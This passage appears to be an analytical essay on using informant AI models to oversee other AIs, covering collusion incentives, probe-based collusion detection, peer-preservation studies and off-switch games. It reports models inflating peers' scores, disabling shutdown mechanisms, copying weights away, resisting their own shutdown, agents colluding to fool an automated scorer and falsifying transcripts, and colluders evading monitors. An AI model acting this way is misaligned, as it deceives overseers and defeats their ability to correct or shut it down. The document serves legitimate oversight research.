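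Leniency also makes it easier for an informant that has already kept quiet to come forward. Suppose exposing the AI today would reveal the informant's earlier silence and bring it a penalty of 0.5. At L = 0.7, this raises the reward needed to break the deal from 0.5 to 1, and an amnesty brings it back to 0.5. The AI itself is harder to tempt, since confession would normally lead to shutdown. The developer would have to offer it something better than it could expect if caught, such as repair and a later restart.

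Rewards for exposure must not encourage false accusations. The informant loses 1 if a safe AI is shut down, so any reward above 1 would tempt it to lie if investigators accepted all fabricated evidence. At L = 0.7, a reward between 0.5 and 1 prevents both collusion and false accusations. At L = 0.9, the developer must offer more than 1.5 to prevent a deal, and investigators must then reject more than a third of false accusations. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards, or retaliate against agents that report them.

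Collusive deals are harder to enforce when the parties are rotated or meet only once. Tirole's examples are organisations that move their managers around, outside consultants, and journal referees who deal with an author once and anonymously. In the calculation above, a deal at L = 0.7 fails if the AI and the informant expect to interact fewer than two times on average.

Replacing an informant with a copy of itself may achieve nothing, since whatever led the first to keep quiet may lead the second to do the same. A replacement from a different developer is more likely to have different goals, and the AI will find its behavior harder to predict. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms each reduced collusion among language models.

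Limiting contact between the AI and its informant makes it harder for them to agree on terms or check that each has kept them. A developer can restrict their messages to what the task requires and hide the informant's reports from the AI. Idowu and colleagues point out that such limits also hinder legitimate cooperation and can prevent an agent from reporting a deal. The informant therefore needs its own channel to the overseer that the AI cannot read or block.

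Penalties can work well when the offence is easy to see. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs almost stopped colluding when the penalty for charging more than the market average was large enough. A monitor's silence has no such obvious benchmark, because an honest monitor is also silent when it finds nothing. A developer can also alter a penalised model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record.

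### Can the overseer detect collusion?

Some detectors of collusion between language models have had almost perfect results. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that these results are misleading. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had private instructions to secretly steer the vote towards the wrong option. The detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

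Earlier tests had compared agents that were instructed to collude with agents that were not. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. A published probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe almost always ranked the two correctly, but only 61% of the time once they removed the instruction from the text the model was reading. The probe was mostly detecting the instruction, and only slightly the decision to follow it.

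They then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. This probe ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time without the instruction. When set to flag 1% of innocent discussions, the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position caught only 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote.

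An AI and its informant would probably collude without being instructed to, and the evidence that probes can detect such collusion is mixed. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, a probe that had mostly detected instructions flagged every affected discussion, but also more than a fifth of the innocent ones. A probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the affected discussions. On recorded discussions from another study, in which agents colluded openly without instructions, the first probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on the words used did much better.

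Agents that know about the detector are harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the colluders that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity, the instruction-reading probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, the share fell to 55%, although resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss.

Even an unreliable detector can deter a deal if the penalty is large enough. At L = 0.7, the pair gains 0.5 by hiding an unsafe AI. Suppose the overseer responds to detection by shutting the AI down and penalising the informant, for instance by no longer using that model as a monitor. With a 45% chance of detection, a penalty above about 0.61 makes the deal unprofitable. With a 5% chance, the penalty has to exceed 9.5.

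False alarms limit how readily a developer can impose such penalties. If one pair in 1,000 is colluding, and a detector catches 45% of colluding pairs but wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about one alarm in 23 will be correct. Unless the developer investigates before acting, most of the informants it penalises will be honest.

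## Do today's AI models report on one another, and do they miss the same things?

The calculations so far have assumed a value for L, the weight an informant puts on the AI's wish to run. In 2026, researchers began to gather evidence about its real size by asking one model to judge another when an honest judgment would lead to shutdown. An informant with no sympathy for the AI can still fail the overseer if it overlooks the same dangers as everyone else, and researchers have also measured this overlap.

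### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. In one scenario, a "critic" model works for a fictional company and scores 20 answers by another AI agent, its peer. According to a policy document, the company will shut down any agent whose average score falls below a threshold, such as 80%. The peer's answers deserve a lower score than that, so honest scoring would lead to its shutdown. The critic is not instructed to protect the peer.

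The critic also receives a memory file describing how the peer has treated it in the past. In the standard set-up, described in the supplement to a later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the file covers 47 rounds of trust games between the two and gives a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The games are unrelated to the grading task. The critic and the peer share a model name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, so the critic has reason to think it is judging a copy of itself.

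A critic might give high scores innocently, for instance because it makes the same arithmetic mistakes as the peer. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline:

score inflation = share of scores inflated past the threshold when the policy threatens shutdown − the same share when no policy mentions shutdown.

All eight models protected their peers in some way. GLM 4.7 misled its users most often, according to tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian news report. Other models more often interfered with the shutdown itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. A model's history with its peer made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in only about 15%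 of trials when it did not regard the peer as a partner, according to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report. Models still gave some protection to peers with whom they had a bad history.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently. It often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and in some cases tried to talk the user out of it. A refusal is much more useful to an overseer than a false score, because if a critic refuses only when an honest grade would lead to shutdown, the overseer can infer the grade from its refusal.

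These experiments probably overstate how far a model would go to protect a dangerous AI. Most of the peers were poor performers, and keeping a poor performer running does little harm. As the section on overlapping interests showed, an informant starts to protect an unsafe AI at a lower L when the AI can do less harm. The threshold is 0.8 in the running example, where the harm is 4, but it would be 0.2 if the harm were 0.25. A critic with a mild preference for its peer could therefore inflate a weak performer's grade and still expose a saboteur.

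The standard prompt also told the critic that it could not ask for clarification and did not need permission. A real monitor might be able to raise an objection with a person. But Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also often moved a peer's weights when it ran in software that companies use to build agents, so the behaviour did not depend on a laboratory tool. Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves when prompts left out language stressing the importance of the task, but Dawn Song, who led this study, told Kahn that her team's prompts never contained such language.

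### How well do the results hold up?

An independent replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. It confirmed that models protect their peers and, in most scenarios, protect good peers more than bad ones, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, the results no longer matched the published ones, possibly because Google had updated the model.

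The replication also found that more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Among five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones tended to protect peers more. An overseer who measures how often a monitor protects its peers therefore cannot assume that the rate will stay the same after an update or even a change of settings.

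AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), another Russian news report, describes a test closer to the shutdown decision. Researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary, and the agents tried to obstruct the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. If an informant in the running example hid unsafe AIs at that rate and otherwise revealed the state, the overseer's payoff would be 0.7 − 1.2 × 0.383, or about 0.24. If the informant hid them 99% of the time, an overseer who trusted it would get about −0.49, almost as bad as running every AI without asking.

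A peer can also change how an AI behaves when its own shutdown is at stake. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yang had four models make shutdown decisions under three conditions. The model judged itself with no mention of a peer, itself with a peer in the background, or the peer. A background peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Kahn reports a similar effect in the Berkeley experiments, where Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when a peer was present.

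Disclosure costs are one reason an added informant could make an AI reveal less, and these results suggest another. An AI that knows about a second model may resist shutdown more, even before the second model has reported anything. Some models seemed to value their own survival for the peer's sake. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were shut down. Hiding the informant from the AI would avoid this effect, but it would also remove the threat of exposure that makes an opposed informant useful.

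Yang sorts the four models' responses into three profiles: secretly overriding the instructions, refusing on principle and complying fully. A developer who tests several models may therefore find one that will report its peers.

### Why would one model protect another?

Song told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. According to the paper, the model may be playing a role, copying a pattern from its training data, or applying what it learned about harm in safety training too broadly, or it may really want to preserve other models.

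To test whether the models were protecting the AI peer out of loyalty to AI, the replication swapped the peer for a human employee who would lose their job if the score was low. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. That result fits a broad reluctance to harm anyone, or a habit of grading generously when someone's future is at stake, better than it fits loyalty to AI.

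Models may still show some favouritism on top of that general reluctance. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured in seven settings how far five models acted as though other models' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard, followed by Kimi K3. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both treated instances of their own model family better than other models. An overseer who wants a low L therefore has a reason to choose an informant from another family.

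Claude Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when helping required little sacrifice and when the other model expressed more distress. The effect of distress matters for shutdown because an AI can express distress at any time. If a monitor reads everything the AI writes, the AI can try to raise the monitor's L during the investigation. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured apparent regard and that the same behaviour could have other causes.

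The cause affects what a developer can do. In the Stuttgart and Oxford test, one agent said that shutting down the other system would be like murder if it destroyed the data that carried that system's memory or identity. A monitor that reasons this way might report more freely if it knew that the developer would keep the weights. Alternatively, the developer could avoid telling the monitor what the score is for, as in Potter and colleagues' baseline condition. A capable monitor may guess the purpose anyway, since there are few other reasons to ask whether an AI has sabotaged its work.

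### Evidence that models do report wrongdoing

Models sometimes report misconduct without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that gave the model command-line access, a prompt encouraging it to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

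Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged many such cases. The rate at which agents contacted an outside party varied widely between model families. Prompting the agent to act morally raised the rate considerably. More complex tasks lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent something else to do.

Both pieces of evidence concern wrongdoing by people, so they show that some models will expose someone they work for, but not that they will expose another AI. In both, nobody had asked the models to report. A monitor has explicit instructions to report, which should help, although it usually also has a complex task and a detailed workflow. The most useful lesson is that the reporting rate depends heavily on the prompt. The developer therefore partly sets L, but if the monitor has to read the AI's own text, the AI can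 try to influence L too.

Competition can lead a model to act against its peers. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a test from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 forcibly terminated a competing agent. In some cases it also hid its own misconduct from evaluators or made another agent's evaluation worse.

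An overseer could therefore get an opposed informant just by making two AIs compete. But this informant's goal was to get rid of its rival, and it would damage the rival's evaluation to do so. If the overseer could not check its reports, they would be cheap talk, and acting on them would lead her to shut down safe AIs. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it shows what a model can do under pressure rather than what it usually does.

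### What agents do in groups

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the case. They describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, many about how to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined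 because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents cooperated without needing the payments or enforcement that a deal between self-interested parties requires. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the rest could learn from the results, sometimes under pressure from other agents. The incident also weakens the case for relying on isolation to prevent collusion, since the developer tried to isolate these agents and failed.

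The incident's implications for a monitor are less clear. The agents shared an aim, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, and their task did not include watching one another. Perhaps 50 of the 533 did not join the attack quickly. Drexler argues that a single informant can expose a conspiracy, but an agent can stay out of an attack without reporting it.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample also expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some false record of what the agent had done, though always on a small scale. Every agent the investigators saw discussing tampering meant to fool the automated scorer, not a person, but a monitor reading the same transcripts would see the same false record. Much of the theory of disclosure assumes that an AI can withhold evidence but not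 fake it, and a transcript meets that condition only if the AI cannot write to the log.

Misconduct can also spread from one agent to another. Over time the agents used the board mainly to share information and ideas, mostly about how to cheat. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

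A monitor constantly reviews other agents' misconduct, so it may be especially exposed to this effect. The agents on the board were all taking the same test, and a monitor with a different task might resist better. Even so, two informants that start out honest and make independent errors may not stay that way if they can see each other's work. An overseer could reduce the risk by using a copy of the monitor with no memory of earlier cases for each review.

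### What a human auditor adds

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what an outside auditor contributes. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version from Anthropic. For a review published in May, Anthropic shared more non-public material behind its argument that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public version of the report, so an auditor can also affect what the developer discloses.

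In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that rating in October. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's report but affirmed that the risk was low. An overseer who asked only whether METR agreed with the rating would not learn that it doubted how Anthropic had reached it.

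An auditor's access to unpublished material is valuable because outsiders can't tell why a public report leaves something out. The developer may be hiding something that reflects badly on it, or protecting security or trade secrets.

The overseer may not learn everything that the auditor does. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The omissions make no difference if the overseer is the developer's own management, but a regulator or the public has to take those conclusions largely on trust.

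OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, but the report partly remedies this by stating at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers who trust the investigators can therefore assume that a gap hides nothing important unless the report says otherwise. The investigators also took no payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to go easy on it, although their future access still depends on its goodwill.

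Human auditors increasingly depend on AI as well. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts with Wijk and colleagues, who needed models to analyse them in the time available. Critics objected that one of these models was responsible for some of the misconduct. Even if such a model is honest, it may not notice what is wrong with a transcript it could have written itself.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

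Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability, across many questions, that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and higher values mean they share more mistakes. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, whereas an older measure counted any two wrong answers.

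The measure is easy to apply to monitors that either flag a case or pass it. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe AIs. If they err independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the unsafe cases, and both miss only 1%. Suppose instead that they agree on 91%. Then κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, which is 0.5. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, κ equals the ordinary correlation ρ between their misses, and the share of unsafe AIs that both miss is

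m² + ρ × m(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

In the running example, the overseer loses 0.012 for each 1% of unsafe AIs that get past the monitors. One monitor that misses 10% of unsafe AIs is worth 0.58 to her if it raises no false alarms. Adding a second such monitor raises the total to about 0.69 if their misses are independent, but only to 0.63 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. In general, correlation reduces the value the second monitor adds by a fraction equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

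Adding more monitors may not solve the problem, because they may all miss the same unsafe AIs. Suppose the correlation arises because every monitor overlooks the same 5.3% of unsafe AIs, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 10% overall, and the correlation between any two monitors' misses is about 0.5.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot | Worth, if independent | Worth, with a shared blind spot |
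|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 5.3% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

False alarms further reduce the value of a second monitor. If each monitor also flags 5% of safe AIs, independently of the other, and the overseer shuts down any AI that either one flags, the second monitor's extra false alarms reduce its benefit to her by about 0.03. With correlated misses, its net benefit is then only about 0.02.

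Wrongly assuming that monitors are independent is most dangerous when the stakes are high. After two monitors have passed an AI, an overseer who makes this mistake would put the probability that it is unsafe at 0.4%, when it is really 2.3%. Both figures are far below her limit of 20%, so the mistake doesn't affect her decision in the running example. But if her loss from an unsafe AI were 99 instead of 4, her limit would be 1%. She would leave the AI on, expecting an average payoff of 0.40, but would actually get −0.93.

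### How alike are real models?

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the evidence suggests that real models are far from independent. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two collections of hard questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and results from a few models with an unusual architecture suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

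Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in other data. They looked at how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Collection of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong. The fact that a monitor comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it has different blind spots.

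These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong. To work out a joint miss rate, the overseer also needs to know how often that happens. Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and models that are now out of date. Still, better models tended to make more similar mistakes, so the mistakes of newer models may be even more alike, unless developers have since found ways to make them differ.

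Shared mistakes also bias models that judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84), and the effect remained after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer too.

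A model can have this bias without any loyalty to its peer, so the bias would also be present in the baseline that Potter and colleagues subtract. Subtracting that baseline is right for measuring how much a model is trying to protect its peer, but the whole error affects the overseer, including the critic's honest mistakes. Rewarding informants for confirmed exposures could change what they are willing to report, but it can't make them report problems they don't detect.

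The two problems also affect different kinds of unsafe AI. An AI that does harm by mistake is most likely to go unnoticed by a monitor that would have made the same mistake. A deceptive AI hides things deliberately, so a similar monitor might recognise the trick, but the AI can also use its own judgment to predict what the monitor will overlook. A copy of the AI is therefore a poor informant for either kind, even if it isn't trying to protect the original.

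### Should the second monitor be different or better?

Diversity among monitors does help. Koran and colleagues (2026) built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini and combined them in groups. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that 94.6% of the varied groups of five did better than a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The best varied group of three gained 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors. All twelve monitors used the same underlying model, so a developer can get some of the benefit without a second supplier.

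But varied groups of five monitors did not consistently beat one much stronger monitor, GPT-5.1. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* extends the comparison to monitors with different weights and training histories, and finds that a monitor's skill matters more to the group than whether it comes from a different model family.

That is a little surprising, since better models share more mistakes. In the example, adding a second monitor that misses half of all unsafe AIs but errs independently would bring the joint miss rate down to 5%. Adding an equally skilled partner whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would bring it down only to 5.5%. Practice probably differs from this calculation partly because weak monitors raise false alarms. Weak monitors may also fail on the difficult cases that strong ones miss, and then their errors would not be independent. Even with the same correlation,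 a partner that misses only 5% of unsafe AIs would reduce the joint rate to about 3.8%, so extra skill can outweigh the overlap.

The overseer can measure the overlap by testing both monitors on the same 200 AIs that she knows are unsafe. She should expect about 2 of them to get past both monitors if the monitors' errors are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Her estimate of the overlap will tend to be too low, because the test includes only AIs that someone has already recognised as unsafe and so leaves out dangers that every person and model has overlooked.

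## Does a better-informed overseer get an AI that accepts shutdown?

The calculations so far assume that the AI abides by the overseer's decision, but it may be able to act before she decides or disable the off-switch. Whether it defers to her depends partly on what it expects her to decide, and an informant changes that expectation. Giving the overseer better information could therefore make an AI less willing to defer.

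This can happen even when the AI wants exactly what the human wants. Garber and colleagues introduced the partially observable off-switch game, in which the AI can act, wait for the human or switch itself off, as in the original game, but it and the human each see only part of the situation. Both get the same payoff, waiting carries no penalty and the human makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint policy, the pair of rules that gives the highest average payoff.

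### The File Deletion Game

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. They cannot talk, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

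| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user can base her decision only on her version number. She blocks the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows the code is modern whenever the AI waits, so she lets the code run on 2.0 and blocks it on 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other joint policy does as well. The user is therefore better off even though the AI bypasses her half the time. If the AI could tell her which code it had, always waiting would give an average payoff of 2, the highest possible here.

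### How more information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.3 that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can take the decision alone, even if it doesn't know the whole state. There is a best joint policy in which the AI always waits if its observations add nothing to the human's, and one in which it never waits if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's.

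Propositions 4.9 and 4.11 show that telling the human more can make the AI wait less often, and so can telling the AI less.

The example for Proposition 4.9 has three system versions and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. She blocks the code if the digit is 1, because the code is then worth −0.75 on average, and allows it if the digit is 2. The AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1.

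If an informant tells the user the full version number, the best joint policy is for the AI to run type A code at once and wait only with type B, which the user allows on 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always waited. Once the user can recognise version 1.1, she allows code on it because type B code is valuable there. If the AI also waited with type A code, she would wrongly allow it on 1.1 and wrongly block it on 1.0. The AI cannot tell her which type it has, so it does better to run type A code without asking.

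For Proposition 4.11, the AI decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI sees how many bugs there are:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An AI that can tell all three cases apart waits when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, which gives an average of 11/6. An AI that cannot tell "some" from "many" waits only when there are few, and the average falls to 5/3. For this AI, going ahead is worth the occasional small loss, because waiting would also stop it from fixing an expert's code when there are many bugs.

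### Limited messages

Letting the AI talk to the human solves the problem completely if the AI has a separate message for each thing it might have seen. The human then knows everything the AI knows, and the AI can always defer to the human. Proposition 5.7 shows that a smaller vocabulary can reduce deference.

Here is a slightly altered version of the example behind it. (In the printed version, a policy of always waiting ties with the one below.) The AI makes one of three observations and the human makes one of four, all equally likely:

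| Human's observation | AI sees 1 | AI sees 2 | AI sees 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the AI always waits and the human allows the action only in the last row, for an average of 2.5. With two messages, the AI tells her whether it has seen 1 or 2, where a mistake would be serious, and acts alone when it has seen 3, which raises the average to 3.25. With three messages, it always waits again, and the average is 3.58. Garber and colleagues show that in cases built by making the third observation more common, a single extra message can take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

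Proposition 5.8, on messages from the human, gives an example in which a one-bit message leads the AI to wait in some cases where it otherwise would not. Without the message, the AI waits after only one of its five possible observations and switches itself off after the other four, so "waiting less" in these theorems does not always mean avoiding shutdown.

### Is less deference harmful?

The average payoff under the best joint policy never falls when either party learns more or gets more messages, because they can ignore information that doesn't help. The user in the version-number example gained 1/3 when the informant arrived, although the AI consulted her less. When the AI lost the ability to count bugs, deference and payoff both fell. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the human. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise defines the problem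 relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

The guarantee requires the human to take the AI's behaviour into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's choice to wait. Extra information can then lower the payoff, in one example from 1/2 to 1/3, because it makes her too cautious in cases where the AI would have screened out the bad actions itself. With such a human, the AI still waits less in both the version-number and bug-fixing examples, so this effect does not depend on hidden signals between them.

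Garber and colleagues point out that an AI that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff it and the human maximise could still do harm, because that payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. They also leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

A developer could instead make deference a priority in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five goals: waiting for the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Waiting is weighted so heavily that no gain on the other goals can outweigh it, so the AI waits regardless of what it or the human knows. In the File Deletion Game, this would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the AI could not describe the code, but raise it to 2 if it could. Nayebi also proves that a fully correctable AI can still do net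 harm, because preventing harm also depends on someone using the off-switch well. The guarantee covers an AI that has these goals, at least approximately, and training a model to have them is a separate problem.

### When the overseer has to be wary

More information can also increase deference. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Pulling the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot can see the bracket, but the operator cannot, and she estimates a 30% chance that it is broken. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100.

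With those odds, the operator expects to gain 49 by letting the robot proceed. If she doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, she will say yes, so the robot has no reason to ask even when it knows the bracket is broken. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a break was above about 34%. An informant that raised her estimate from 30% to 35% could lead the robot to ask, provided the robot knew her estimate had changed.

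She could get the same result without an informant by agreeing with the robot that a question means danger. Although the robot is not sure how much she minds accidents, it would then ask about a broken bracket if it saw more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want to stop. Without an informant or this agreement, she has to learn about the danger from shelves that have already toppled.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a series of such decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. She can intervene only if it asks. In the main version, both lose a large amount if the AI does something unsafe and a small amount each time it asks or she oversees, so asking is worthwhile only when the risk is high.

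Overman and Bayati prove that if a safe joint policy exists, there is one that uses the least possible oversight, and neither side can improve on it without giving up safety. In a more general version, they give conditions under which an AI that gains by acting instead of asking cannot harm the human by doing so. One condition is that a single shared quantity tracks what each side gains by changing its behaviour. Another is, roughly, that being asked has no separate benefit for the human.

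One experiment tested the idea on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the AI and the human, and learned separately from the shared reward. By the end of training, the model playing the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The theory does not guarantee this outcome, because an AI that never asks and a human who never oversees can also be best replies to each other. Real people might settle into that pattern more easily than a model trained on thousands of examples.

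The shared penalty does most of the work. In an appendix, Overman and Bayati consider a human whose only possible intervention is shutdown and an AI that does not share her costs. The AI's gain from acting instead of asking is then

(probability that she oversees) × (value to the AI of carrying on).

This is never negative for an AI that values running, so the AI never gains by asking. Their guarantee for this case also requires that carrying on be worth at least as much to the overseer as to the AI. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because leaving the AI on without further information is worth 1 to the AI and −0.5 to the overseer.

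### An AI that simply wants to run

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a capable agent has a standing incentive to make people less likely to override it, unless it values the override as a source of correction. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models tampered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in the paper's own tests does not show that the model has a goal of self-preservation.

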